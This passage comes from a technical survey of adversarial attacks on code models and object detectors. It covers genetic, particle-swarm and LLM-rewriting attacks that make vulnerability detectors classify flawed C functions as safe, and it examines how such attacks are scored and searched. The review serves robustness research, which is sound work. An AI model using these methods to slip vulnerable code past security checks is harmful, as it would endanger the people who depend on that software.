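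| Mutation | Success at a rate of 1% | Success at a rate of 25% | Generations needed at 1% | Generations needed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 96.1% | 100% | about 100 | 9 |
| Short list | 100% | 99.9% | about 11 | 2 |
| Harmless dead code | 90.0% | 99.5% | about 65 | about 13 |
| Flawed dead code | 90.0% | 99.6% | about 75 | about 13 |

These rates are much higher than ALERT's for defect detection, but the victim is an older type of network and the new names don't have to look natural. In one of the paper's examples, the variables `x` and `y` become `home` and `water`.

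With the short list and a high mutation rate, the search needed only two generations. That left little chance to build on earlier results, so picking names at random might have worked almost as well. Mercuri and colleagues argue that evolution explores the model more efficiently than random sampling, but they report no random baseline.

In the experiments with the short list, `out_of_bounds` and `out_of_bounds_write` appeared most often in the vulnerable functions that the network misclassified as safe, even though both names suggest a vulnerability. Mercuri and colleagues suspect a bias in the training data. Adding flawed dead code also made the network more likely to classify a function as safe, even though the function then contained more code that looked vulnerable.

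Some of the altered functions may not compile, because the list of names can include functions and structures that other files define.

### Searching over edits to the syntax tree

Applis, Panichella and Marang (2023), in *Searching for Quality*, looked for edits that lower a model's average performance. They attacked code2vec, the same model as Yefet and colleagues, which ranks its proposed names by confidence. They measured performance by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall over the words in the name. If the right name is `getFileSize` and the model proposes `getSize`, both proposed words are correct but one of the right name's three words is missing, so F1 is 0.8.

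A candidate in this search is a list of edits. Each edit consists of a place in the program's syntax tree and one of seven transformations:

- wrapping an expression in `if (true)`;
- wrapping it in the `else` branch of `if (false)`;
- wrapping it in a small function that returns its input unchanged;
- adding a neutral element, such as `+ 0`;
- adding an unused variable;
- renaming a variable;
- renaming a parameter.

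The genetic algorithm keeps ten candidates, each a list of edits. To choose a parent, it draws four at random and takes the best. Crossover swaps edits between two lists at random positions, and mutation either adds edits (80% of the time) or removes one. Removal keeps useless edits from piling up. In Mercuri and colleagues' dead-code experiments, by contrast, the search never removes a block it has added.

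Applis and colleagues used a sample of 350 Java programs. Their method section describes ten runs per program for each combination of two algorithms and two measures, or 14,000 runs in total. But they also report about 400 hours of computing, and most runs took around four hours, which is enough time for only about 100 runs. Each run therefore probably modified the whole sample at once and used the average F1 as its fitness. If so, the experiment tested general robustness rather than attacking a particular program.

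Genetic search lowered F1 from 0.50 to 0.40, and random search lowered it to 0.47. By the end, a run of genetic search had about a 99% chance of beating a run of random search. This comparison is better evidence for evolutionary search than Mercuri and colleagues provide, because both methods used the same edits and time limit.

The most common edits in the successful candidates were `if (true)` and the function that returns its input. Renaming variables was the least common. Yefet and colleagues found that one new name was enough to mislead code2vec, but they used gradients to pick the name. Here, a candidate records only which variable to rename, not the new name, so selection cannot favour good names.

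Which edits work best also depends on how the model represents a program. Code2vec samples paths through the syntax tree, 200 per method by default. Wrapping an expression in `if (true)` adds six nodes to the tree, while renaming a variable adds none. The added nodes create new paths, which can push useful ones out of the sample. The best edits against code2vec may therefore be poor ones against CodeBERT, which processes code as a sequence of words and symbols.

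Several of Applis and colleagues' experiments failed. They tried to find small sets of edits with a large effect by weighting both goals equally in the fitness function. The drop in F1 was nearly proportional to the number of edits, so the goals cancelled out and the fitness barely changed. The search also failed to raise F1.

A direct search also failed to change the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages a score over all methods: 1 if the correct name is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. But when the search lowered F1, MRR improved from 0.56 to 0.68. Applis and colleagues think the edits led code2vec to propose shorter names, which are closer in length to the correct ones but share fewer words with them when they are wrong. They could not explain why the direct search for a higher MRR did not find the same edits.

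### HogVul's two channels

Many attacks either rename parts of a program or change its structure, but not both. *HogVul* (Jingxiao Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of edit against detectors of vulnerable code. A different Yang, Zhou Yang, led the work on ALERT.

The renaming channel uses particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is a complete set of renamings for the program. Some particles start with the names most similar to the originals, and the others start with random picks from the same pool. HogVul updates a particle's velocity with the usual formula:

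new velocity = *w* × old velocity + *c*₁ × pull towards the particle's own best + *c*₂ × pull towards the swarm's best.

In an ordinary swarm, the pull is the difference between two lists of numbers. Names cannot be subtracted, so HogVul treats velocity as a tendency to adopt a particular name. Jingxiao Yang and colleagues give the example of a particle that has renamed `copied` to `read_bytes`. If another particle has lowered the victim's confidence further by using `total_read`, the first particle becomes more likely to switch to that name. The weights *w*, *c*₁ and *c*₂ change during the search so that the particles explore widely at first and gather around the best solution later.

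HogVul's structural channel rewrites parts of the program, for example by turning `while (1)` into `for (;;)`. It weights each type of structure by how often it occurs, and multiplies the weight by 1.8 for types that control flow, such as loops and `if` statements. It then chooses a type with probability proportional to its weight. For example, in a function with two `for` loops, one `if` statement and three structures of a type that doesn't control flow, the weights are 3.6, 1.8 and 3.0. The probability of choosing a `for` loop is therefore 43%, compared with 33% without the multiplier.

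HogVul decides where to make the edit by masking parts of the code and measuring how much each one affects the victim model's prediction. Jingxiao Yang and colleagues call this a "masking-based gradient analysis", although a black-box attack would not normally have access to gradients. In their pseudocode, the step appears to need only the model's outputs on the masked code, much like ALERT's importance scores.

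Each channel has its own population, but they share the best solution found so far. If the confidence does not fall for a fixed number of consecutive rounds, HogVul switches to the other channel, which starts from the shared best solution. For example, if renaming stalls at a confidence of 0.60, the structural channel starts from the renamed program and tries to rewrite its loops. If that lowers the confidence to 0.54, the renaming channel can later continue from the rewritten version, where different names may work.

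### HogVul's results

Jingxiao Yang and colleagues compared HogVul with ALERT and with DIP, a 2023 attack that inserts dead code. They attacked CodeT5, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, each trained to classify functions as vulnerable or safe. The three datasets, Devign, DiverseVul and BigVul, contain functions from real C or C++ projects. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Victim | ALERT | DIP | HogVul | Gain over the better baseline |
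|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | CodeT5 | 81.51% | 53.05% | 97.28% | 15.77 points |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 78.35% | 59.75% | 89.71% | 11.36 points |
| Devign | GraphCodeBERT | 79.02% | 49.45% | 91.60% | 12.58 points |
| DiverseVul | CodeT5 | 59.98% | 74.53% | 96.50% | 21.97 points |
| DiverseVul | CodeBERT | 44.89% | 67.68% | 80.61% | 12.93 points |
| DiverseVul | GraphCodeBERT | 46.15% | 59.59% | 81.73% | 22.14 points |
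| BigVul | CodeT5 | 48.14% | 72.32% | 84.76% | 12.44 points |
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 56.02% | 67.65% | 75.29% | 7.64 points |
| BigVul | GraphCodeBERT | 56.06% | 56.00% | 90.00% | 33.94 points |

HogVul has the highest success rate in every row of the table. The abstract reports an average improvement of 26.05%, meaning percentage points. This is the average of the gains given in the text, 26.37 points over ALERT and 25.72 over DIP. The gain over DIP calculated from the table is 25.27 points, so someone may have swapped two digits, but this hardly affects the result.

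The larger problem is that averaging HogVul's gains over both baselines inflates the result by including its gains over the weaker one. ALERT does better on Devign and DIP on DiverseVul, and an attacker would use whichever works better. Against the better baseline in each row, HogVul's average gain is 16.75 points.

The published table also has a column of improvements, but it is unreliable. Its first two entries match the gain over the mean of the two baselines, but the other seven do not. For example, it lists 24.36 points for both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on BigVul, when the gains over that mean are 13.46 and 33.97 points.

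Even 16.75 points may overstate the benefit of searching over both kinds of edit together. An attacker could run ALERT and then try DIP on the programs where ALERT failed. If the two attacks failed independently, this would succeed on about 86% of programs on average, compared with 87.5% for HogVul. In practice the two attacks probably tend to fail on the same programs, so the true figure would be lower. Comparing HogVul with this two-step attack would show whether the shared solution and the switching are worth having.

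In an ablation, Jingxiao Yang and colleagues tested HogVul's three parts separately and in combination. They report that any two parts work better than one, and all three work best. This supports using both kinds of edit, but it doesn't show that a particle swarm is the right way to search for them.

For that, they compare the paths of four search methods through the space of programs: a particle swarm, a genetic algorithm, a greedy search and MHM. The swarm's best solutions form the most compact clusters, and its final population is the least diverse. They interpret this as convergence on good solutions, but a swarm that had settled on a poor solution would look just as compact. Comparing the four methods' success rates with the same edits and the same number of queries would be a more direct test.

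HogVul leads on query efficiency in six of the nine cases and trails a baseline in the other three. Query efficiency is the success rate divided by the number of queries, so an attack that succeeds on 80% of programs with 400 queries scores twice as high as one that succeeds on 90% with 900.

ALERT's results give reason for caution about all of these percentages. Zhou Yang and colleagues reported a success rate of 53.62% for ALERT against CodeBERT on Devign, but the HogVul paper reports 78.35% for the same attack. The two tests used separately trained copies of CodeBERT and possibly different data, since one paper counts 27,318 functions in Devign and the other counts more than 48,000. This 25-point difference is larger than HogVul's average gain over the better baseline.

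The HogVul paper also reports CodeBLEU scores of about 0.3 for ALERT's programs on DiverseVul and BigVul. Half of the usual CodeBLEU score comes from the syntax tree and the data flow, which ignore variable names, so an attack that only renames variables should normally score at least 0.5. ALERT may not have run as intended on those two datasets, where its success rates are also much lower than on Devign.

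### A language model as the editor

All of these attacks choose from fixed lists of names or fixed rules for rewriting code. An evolutionary search could instead mutate the most promising programs by having a language model rewrite them, then select which versions to keep.

*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to edit code, but without evolutionary search. The attack finds the places in a vulnerable function where any of 19 rules could apply, picks one of the suitable rules at random, and prompts the model to apply it without changing what the code does. If the detector still reports the vulnerability, the attack tries another rule or prompt, up to a set number of attempts. It keeps no population and does not rank failed attempts by confidence, so it can work when the detector returns only a label.

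The highest success rates were 81.5% on BigVul, against StarCoder2, and 60.3% on Devign, against CodeGen2.5. Jung and colleagues list these models at 3 billion and 2 billion parameters, compared with 125 million for CodeBERT. In the same tests, ALERT and three other attacks mostly stayed below 40%. Prompting a language model without the rules was 15 to 30% less successful.

On each dataset, the attack had its highest success rate against the detector that was least accurate before the attack, so their size may not be why the larger models were fooled. CodeGen2.5 classified only 52.6% of the Devign functions correctly, which is close to guessing.

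Letting a language model rewrite code also makes it harder to guarantee that the program still works. Jung and colleagues report that 97.19% of the altered programs compiled and 91.88% passed their unit tests. Some of the failures may come from the rewriting rules. One rule turns `if (C) A; else B;` into a `switch` statement that runs `A` when `C` equals 1 and `B` otherwise. In the C language, an `if` condition counts as true for any value except zero. The expression `flags & 4` can only be 0 or 4, so a program that used it as the condition would always run `B` after the edit.

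## Scoring an attack on a code model

An attack on a code model is easy to judge if the model returns a label, and much harder if it returns a sentence or a program. Researchers usually score summaries and translations against a human-written reference, and decide how far the score has to fall for the attack to succeed. They can run tests on generated programs instead.

### When the answer is a label

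In defect detection, clone detection and authorship attribution, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's predicted label. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) and the ALERT study both attack only programs that the model originally classified correctly.

Even with labels, success rates can mean different things. *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* divides the number of successful examples by the number of examples the attack generates. If an attack produces ten altered versions of one program and six fool the model, this rate is 60%. But the attacker needs only one working version, and the share of programs with at least one is 100%.

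### BLEU and the half-score rule

BLEU measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference. Its usual form looks at runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the text's *n*-word runs that also occur in the reference, counting each run at most as many times as it appears there. BP, a penalty for short texts, equals 1 if the text is longer than the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *c* is the length of the text and *r* is the length of the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, although many papers multiply them by 100.

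BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores a whole set of texts at once. An attacker has to apply it to one sentence, which may share no four-word run with its reference. In that case *p*₄ is zero, and so is the score. Many evaluation programs prevent this by adding small constants, a technique known as smoothing.

Zhou and colleagues count an attack on a summarization or translation model as successful if the output's BLEU or CodeBLEU score falls below half its original value. CodeBLEU is a variant of BLEU for code.

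Suppose the model originally summarizes the earlier function `sum_valid` as "adds the numbers in an array but skips negative ones", which is identical to the reference. The summary's BLEU is 1, so an attack has to bring the score below 0.5. The table shows three summaries the model might write after an attack.

| New summary | Correct? | BLEU | Success by the half-score rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "totals the numbers in an array ignoring those below zero" | Yes | 0.39 | Yes |
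| "adds the numbers in an array but skips positive ones" | No | 0.78 | No |
| "sums all elements except those below zero" | Yes | 0 | Yes |

The first summary shares 5 of its 10 words with the reference, 4 of its 9 word pairs, 3 of its 8 three-word runs and 2 of its 7 four-word runs, so its score is (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7)^(1/4) = 0.39. The rule gets all three cases wrong, because it counts two harmless paraphrases as successful attacks and misses the only summary that would mislead a programmer.

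The change in BLEU also depends on what the model wrote before the attack. If the model had first written "totals the numbers in an array ignoring those below zero" and the attack had changed this to the false summary about positive numbers, BLEU would have doubled from 0.39 to 0.78, indicating an improvement even though the attack had worked.

Real summaries start well below 1. Du and colleagues measured average BLEU scores between 0.15 and 0.19 for three models before any attack. A summary that starts at 0.16 only has to fall to just under 0.08, and losing one phrase it shares with the reference can be enough.

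Du and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an attack on a summary succeeds only if BLEU is 0. They take a score of 0 to mean no match with the reference at all. That holds if the program smooths the score. Without smoothing, a summary also scores 0 if it shares many words with the reference but no run of four words. In the example, this rule does not count the first paraphrase as a success, but it still counts the third sentence and fails to count the false summary.

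These rules affect comparisons between tasks. Du and colleagues conclude that models are less robust when they summarise code than when they classify it. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite this difference in *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention* as a reason to study classification tasks. But a changed label and a BLEU score of zero are different kinds of failure, so a higher success rate on summaries may partly reflect how the researchers defined success.

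### CodeBLEU and code-to-code tasks

CodeBLEU adds syntax trees and data flow to the comparison of words. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, define it as a weighted sum of four scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted match + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match.

The four weights are usually 0.25 each. The weighted match compares single words and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other words. The syntax match is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the new program's syntax tree, ignoring the names at the leaves. The data-flow match is the share of links between variables that the two programs have in common, after standardising the variable names.

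In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the new code has a wrong data type, a wrong variable name, a changed constant and a missing bracket. It would not compile, but its CodeBLEU is still 69.73 out of 100, the average of the four parts (75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67).

A wrong variable can affect the score even less. Ren and colleagues describe a function that should return the mean of an array but returns `x` instead of `y`. Its BLEU is 95.47 and its syntax match is 100. If its weighted match is also about 95, CodeBLEU would be about 73 even with a data-flow match of zero. Data flow makes up only a quarter of the total, so an error that barely changes the words and the syntax tree cannot halve the score.

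Harmless differences also lower the score. In another example, the output differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable, yet BLEU falls to 75.71 and CodeBLEU to 88.04. A renaming attack can therefore lower the score of a correct translation. If an attacker renames `sum` to `total` in a Java function, a correct C# translation will probably use `total` too, while the reference still contains `sum`. Researchers could avoid this by renaming the variable in the reference before they compare.

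Ren and colleagues report that CodeBLEU agrees with programmers' ratings better than BLEU does. But in *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) recommend ChrF, which compares runs of characters, over both. They compared six automatic measures, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, with developers' ratings of generated Python code. On a dataset of mostly one-line programs, a difference of less than five points on any of the measures did not reliably show which of two models the developers preferred.

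Their results concern averages over many programs. They had about 4.5 ratings per program on the one-line dataset, but according to earlier work they cite, judging a single output takes 15. An attacker's success rule decides yes or no on each output, which is a harder test for these measures.

### How CodeAttack measures damage

Jha and Reddy attack translation, bug repair and summarisation in *CodeAttack*. They measure the drop in quality as

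drop = *Q*(original output, reference) − *Q*(output after the attack, reference),

where *Q* is CodeBLEU for translation and repair, and BLEU for summaries. An attack succeeds if the drop is at least φ, a value set in advance. The threshold is therefore a number of points, whereas Zhou and colleagues use a fraction of the original score. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Victim | Before | After | Relative loss | Success rate |
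|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, C# to Java | CodeT5 | 73.99 | 61.72 | 17% | 89.3% |
| Translation, C# to Java | CodeBERT | 71.16 | 54.14 | 24% | 97.7% |
| Translation, C# to Java | GraphCodeBERT | 66.80 | 38.81 | 42% | 98% |
| Repair, Java | CodeT5 | 61.13 | 53.21 | 13% | 99.36% |
| Repair, Java | CodeBERT | 61.33 | 52.02 | 15% | 99.39% |
| Repair, Java | GraphCodeBERT | 62.16 | 51.97 | 16% | 99.52% |
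| Summaries, PHP | CodeT5 | 20.06 | 11.06 | 45% | 82.8% |
| Summaries, PHP | CodeBERT | 19.76 | 10.88 | 45% | 88.32% |
| Summaries, PHP | RoBERTa | 19.06 | 10.98 | 42% | 87.51% |

The repair results suggest that φ was small, since more than 99% of the attacks succeeded but the average score fell by only 8 to 10 points. If all programs had started near the average and none had improved, at most a third could have lost half their score, so the success rate under the half-score rule might have been 33% or less.

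Which task looks easiest to attack also depends on the measure. Repair has the highest attack success rates, translation loses the most points (19 on average), and summarisation has the largest relative loss. Jha and Reddy conclude that translation is the easiest to attack, which fits the loss in points.

Some of the drop in score may not be due to errors by the model. The 8 to 10 points lost in code repair are close to the 12 that Ren and colleagues' example lost from one harmless renaming, although that function was very short. CodeAttack's edits can also introduce syntax errors, and the reference translations don't show how to translate a program that has one. Three people checked the syntax of 60 altered programs per language, and on average judged 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76% of the Python programs to be correct.

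### Running the generated program

Tests avoid the problem of comparing texts. If a model writes a function, researchers can run it on prepared inputs and check the results, so variable names, layout, and the choice between a `for` loop and a `while` loop don't affect the score.

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked InCoder-6B to write a Python function that checks whether all numbers in a list are different. The model correctly wrote `return len(set(data)) == len(data)`. When they paraphrased the description, it wrote `!=` instead of `==`, so the function gave the opposite answer. The new line has a BLEU of 0.76 against the old one if each name and symbol counts as one word. The half-score rule would count this as a failed attack, but almost any test would detect the error.

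The usual summary of test results is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes all the tests. Researchers generate *n* programs for a task, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They then average over all tasks.

A large *k* can hide the effect of an attack. Suppose nine of ten programs pass before an edit to the prompt and five pass after it. Pass@1 falls from 0.90 to 0.50, but pass@5 falls only from 1 to 0.996, because five attempts nearly always include one that works. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a developer who accepts the first suggestion.

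Wang and colleagues extend the measure to the worst case over *s* edits of the same prompt. A model passes only if its programs for all *s* edited prompts are correct. They report three figures:

- Robust Pass is pass@*k* under this stricter condition.
- Robust Drop is the relative loss, (pass@*k* − Robust Pass) / pass@*k*.
- Robust Relative counts changes in both directions, including tasks that the model solves only after an edit.

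Suppose a model solves six of ten tasks from the original prompts. It still solves three of these under every edit but fails each of the other three under at least one. One edit also leads it to solve a task it had failed. Robust Pass is 0.3, Robust Drop is 50%, and Robust Relative is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%.

*ReCode* applies more than 30 kinds of edit to two sets of Python tasks, with five random versions of each. It does not search, so a search over the same edits might find more failures. The table shows its results for CodeGen-16B-mono on the HumanEval tasks. For the last two rows, the prompt contains half of the solution.

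| What the edits change | Pass@1 | Robust Pass | Robust Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.305 | 0.128 | 58% |
| Function name | 0.305 | 0.213 | 30% |
| Code syntax | 0.549 | 0.159 | 71% |
| Code format | 0.549 | 0.354 | 36% |

The syntax row combines six kinds of edit, so a model may have to pass 30 versions of a prompt to count as robust. If it had a 95% chance of solving each version and the failures were independent, it would pass all 30 only 21% of the time. A low Robust Pass therefore does not mean a typical edit does much harm.

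Worst-case scores also magnify mistakes in the edits. Five people rated whether edited prompts kept their meaning, and for 90% of the prompts, at least three said it was exactly preserved. If the other 10% had changed the task, a random set of five edits would contain at least one such prompt 41% of the time. One example replaces "string" with "chain" in a request to search text, which a programmer might also misunderstand.

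### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models in *ReCode*, including CodeGen, date from 2022 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so these figures illustrate how the measure works, not how robust today's models are.

Newer studies often still measure changed labels. The HogVul and *AdvCodeGen* attacks of 2026 both do so, although *AdvCodeGen* targets models with billions of parameters. Sun and colleagues tested their method, AdvSel, on five code models and four tasks, combined with three renaming attacks, including ALERT. It cut queries by 35% to 43%, while success rates fell by less than 1%. Their preliminary study used only classification tasks and tested CodeBERT and CodeT5, which are small by current standards.

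*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) takes the execution-based approach, using Robust Pass to study a system that translates C programs into Rust with a large language model. It combines edits from earlier adversarial attacks with new ones. Tests suit this task well because a correct Rust program can look very different from the reference. They can also score a complete system's final output, which matters because an edit that spoils the first attempt may have no effect on the final program if the system tests its own output and tries again.

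### Failures without an attack

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program in one run and a faulty one in the next. Suppose a model solves a task in 80% of runs, and an edit to the prompt doesn't change that rate. If a researcher runs each prompt once, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the original passes and the edited version fails.

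Taking the worst case makes the problem larger. The chance that five harmless edits all pass is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so Robust Drop would be 59% even though the edits had no effect.

A search that stops at the first failure is even more misleading. If a model solves a task 99% of the time regardless of the edit, a search that tries 200 candidates has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding at least one failure. The attacker would then report an adversarial example that works in only 1% of runs.

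*ReCode* avoids this in its main tests by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word. But users may run the model with different settings. The alternative is to run the original prompt and the final candidate many times after the search has ended. If the original passes 18 of 20 runs and the candidate passes 4 of 20, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Runs from the search itself should not count, because the search selected the candidate for failing them.

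### What a search can climb

In classification tasks, an evolutionary search can follow the victim's confidence, as ALERT and HogVul do.

Sun and colleagues looked for an additional signal in the model's attention, the importance it gives each part of the code. Edits that fooled the model shifted attention more than edits that failed, and the difference was already visible in the early layers. The shift also had to point towards the wrong answer, so its size alone was not a reliable guide. AdvSel uses the shift's size and direction to discard weak candidates before a full query, but it needs access to the early layers, which makes it a grey-box attack.

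BLEU changes in steps. Many edits leave the output unchanged and so give the search no information. When the output does change, the score jumps. For the ten-word summary of `sum_valid`, any change lowers BLEU from 1 to below 0.9, and replacing a word in the middle lowers it to 0.66. Without smoothing, the score also stops guiding the search once it reaches zero.

If the model returns the probability of each output word, the attacker can use a finer measure. CodeAttack hides input words one at a time, much as ALERT does with variable names, and adds up how much the model's scores for the correct output words fall. An evolutionary search could use the same sum as its fitness, which would show progress before any output word changed. But a lower score for the original wording may only mean that the model is close to producing a harmless synonym.

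A test result gives the search the least guidance, because a program either passes or fails. Counting the tests it passes helps a little, but a program with a syntax error fails all of them, however close it is to being correct. The attacker can instead estimate a pass rate by generating several programs from each edited prompt. With 20 programs, the rate moves in steps of 5 percentage points, and near 80% its standard error is about 9 points, so the search could easily select the wrong candidate. At 20 programs per prompt, a population of 30 prompts over ten generations would also need 6,000 queries to attack a single task.

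## Attacks with several objectives at once

An attacker usually wants an adversarial example to fool the model and stay close to the original. Many of the attacks described so far cap the size of the change in advance, for example with an L-infinity limit, and then search only for the strongest effect. Others treat both as objectives, and either add them into one score or keep a set of compromises between them.

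### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose an attack on an object detector has produced four altered versions of a photo of a dog. The attacker wants both numbers in this table to be low.

| Candidate | Confidence in the dog | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 2% |
| B | 0.60 | 5% |
| C | 0.65 | 9% |
| D | 0.30 | 12% |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C because the detector is less confident in B and B changes fewer pixels. None of A, B and D dominates another, because from A to B to D the detector's confidence falls but the number of changed pixels rises.

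A solution is Pareto-optimal if no other possible solution dominates it. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) calls the set of all such solutions the Pareto set, and their objective values the Pareto front. A search compares only the candidates it has tested, so A, B and D are an estimate of the front. A fifth candidate with a confidence of 0.25 and 4% of pixels changed would dominate both B and D.

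Some points on the front are failed attacks. If the detector's threshold is 0.5, only D hides the dog. Even the original photo is on the front, because every altered version changes more pixels.

### One compromise or many

The simplest way to combine two objectives is a weighted sum, such as

score = confidence + *k* × share of pixels changed,

where *k* sets the price of a changed pixel and a lower score is better.

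| Candidate | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.95 | **1.05** |
| B | 0.70 | **0.85** | 1.10 |
| C | 0.83 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| D | **0.54** | 0.90 | 1.50 |

For each value of *k*, one candidate scores best (in bold), so the attacker has to choose *k* before seeing which compromises are available. A search for the Pareto front would return A, B and D, and the attacker could then choose among them.

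A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose B had a confidence of 0.70 and changed 8% of the pixels. Neither A nor D would dominate it. But it would beat A only if *k* were below 2.5 and D only if *k* were above 10, so no value of *k* would select it.

*Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) describes MOEA/D, an algorithm that avoids this problem. It splits the task into many single-objective problems, each with its own weights, and solves them all in one run. In one version, a candidate's score is the largest of its weighted distances from the best value on each objective, and lower scores are better. The best values are a confidence of 0.30 and a pixel share of 2%. With weights of 0.13 for confidence and 0.87 for pixel share, A scores 0.07, the changed B scores 0.05 and D scores 0.09, so the changed B has the best score.

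An attack called "multi-objective" in a paper's title does not always return a Pareto front. Liang and colleagues define Pareto fronts in their paper on GARSDC, but the attack adds its two objectives with equal weights and returns one image.

### How NSGA-II selects candidates

NSGA-II, the second version of the nondominated sorting genetic algorithm, is one of the most common ways to approximate a front with two or three objectives. Like other genetic algorithms, it uses crossover and mutation, but it replaces the single fitness value with a rank and a crowding distance.

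To assign ranks, the algorithm finds all candidates that no other candidate dominates and gives them rank 1. It sets these aside, finds the undominated candidates among the rest, gives them rank 2, and continues until every candidate has a rank. In the dog example, A, B and D have rank 1 and C has rank 2.

The crowding distance keeps the population from gathering in one place. Suppose the search adds candidate E, with a confidence of 0.55 and 6% of pixels changed. E also has rank 1, but the next generation has room for only three candidates. For each objective, NSGA-II measures the gap between a candidate's two neighbours on the front, divides it by the full range of values, and adds up the results:

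- B lies between A and E, so its crowding distance is 0.30/0.55 + 4/10 = 0.95.
- E lies between B and D, so its crowding distance is 0.30/0.55 + 7/10 = 1.25.
- A and D are the two ends of the front, and the algorithm always prefers to keep the ends.

B has the most crowded position, so NSGA-II drops it. The loss is small, because E is almost the same compromise.

NSGA-II chooses parents by the same two criteria. It compares two candidates and selects the one with the lower rank or, if the ranks are equal, the one in the less crowded region (Doan, Yüksel and Cheng, 2022, *Butterfly Effect Attack*).

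An almost unchanged image that does not fool the detector has rank 1, just like an image that hides the dog, and selection keeps it because it lies at the end of the front. The search therefore wastes some of the attacker's queries on children of candidates that are far from a successful attack.

### TM-EVO: a weighted sum with moving weights

McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues chose a weighted sum for TM-EVO (Triple-Metric EvoAttack), their extension of EvoAttack. The search minimises

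fitness = *w*₁ × *M*₁ + *w*₂ × *M*₂ + *w*₃ × *M*₃.

- *M*₁ is the mean confidence over the objects in the original image.
- *M*₂ is the number of changed pixels divided by the number of pixels inside the original boxes.
- *M*₃ is the L2 distance from the original image, divided by the original's distance from an all-black or all-white image, whichever is further away.

TM-EVO's weights start at 0.1 for mean confidence, 0.9 for the share of pixels changed in the boxes and 0.9 for L2 distance, which strongly favours small changes. Suppose a candidate lowers the mean confidence by 0.30 and changes 5% of the pixels in the boxes. It gains 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 for the lower confidence but loses 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the changed pixels. TM-EVO would rank it below the untouched image, even before counting the L2 distance.

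Whenever the best fitness has not improved for ten generations, TM-EVO then raises *w*₁ by 5% and lowers *w*₂ and *w*₃ by 5%. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues do not specify whether this means 5% of the current weight or a fixed 0.05. If it means 5% of the current weight, the example candidate becomes better than the original after five such plateaus, but *w*₁ exceeds the other weights only after 22, when 0.1 × 1.05²² = 0.293 and 0.9 × 0.95²² = 0.291. At ten generations per plateau, that would take 220 of the 400 generations the search allows. If the steps are a fixed 0.05, *w*₁ exceeds the others after nine plateaus.

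Many attacks may succeed before the weights cross, because the mean confidence can fall much further than the other two metrics rise.

After each mutation, TM-EVO also removes noise by restoring some of the altered pixels to their original values. It keeps the cleaner image only if the mean confidence is unchanged and both noise metrics have improved. The probability of removing noise starts at 0.3 and drops by 2% at each plateau. An earlier multi-objective attack on image classifiers had a similar step. Checking the confidence takes another run of the detector, so the step could nearly double the number of queries per generation.

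McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues compared TM-EVO with EvoAttack on five images from COCO and five from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes recorded from a car. They attacked DETR and Faster R-CNN and ran each attack five times per image. Both attacks succeeded in every run, so the comparison is about how much noise they added and how long they took.

On average, TM-EVO changed 60.8% fewer pixels than EvoAttack, and the difference was statistically significant. The other results were mixed:

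- On Faster R-CNN, the L2 norm was 30.9% smaller on average.
- On DETR, the L2 norm was almost the same for COCO images and 10.2% larger for KITTI images.
- On DETR, run times were similar. On Faster R-CNN, TM-EVO was about 112 seconds faster for COCO images and about 112 seconds slower for KITTI images.

If an attack changes 60.8% fewer pixels and the L2 norm stays the same, each remaining pixel has to change by about 60% more on average. A few strongly altered pixels may be easier to see than faint noise over a larger area. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues did not ask people to judge the images, but they name such a test as future work.

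Ten images are too few to show much about detectors in general. The test also doesn't measure the effect of each part of TM-EVO separately. Restoring unnecessary pixels could account for much of the reduction in L0, and EvoAttack could restore them without any change to its fitness function. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues didn't compare their weighted sum with a search for a Pareto front, which they also plan to do.

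### MOAA: a front of renamed programs

MOAA (multi-objective adversarial attack) applies NSGA-II to code models. In *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*, Zhou and colleagues give it three objectives to minimise:

- adversarial loss, which for classifiers appears to be the victim's confidence in the correct label;
- semantic distance between the original and the altered program (the paper calls this "semantic similarity", but lower values are better);
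- modification rate, the share of the program's tokens that the attack has changed.

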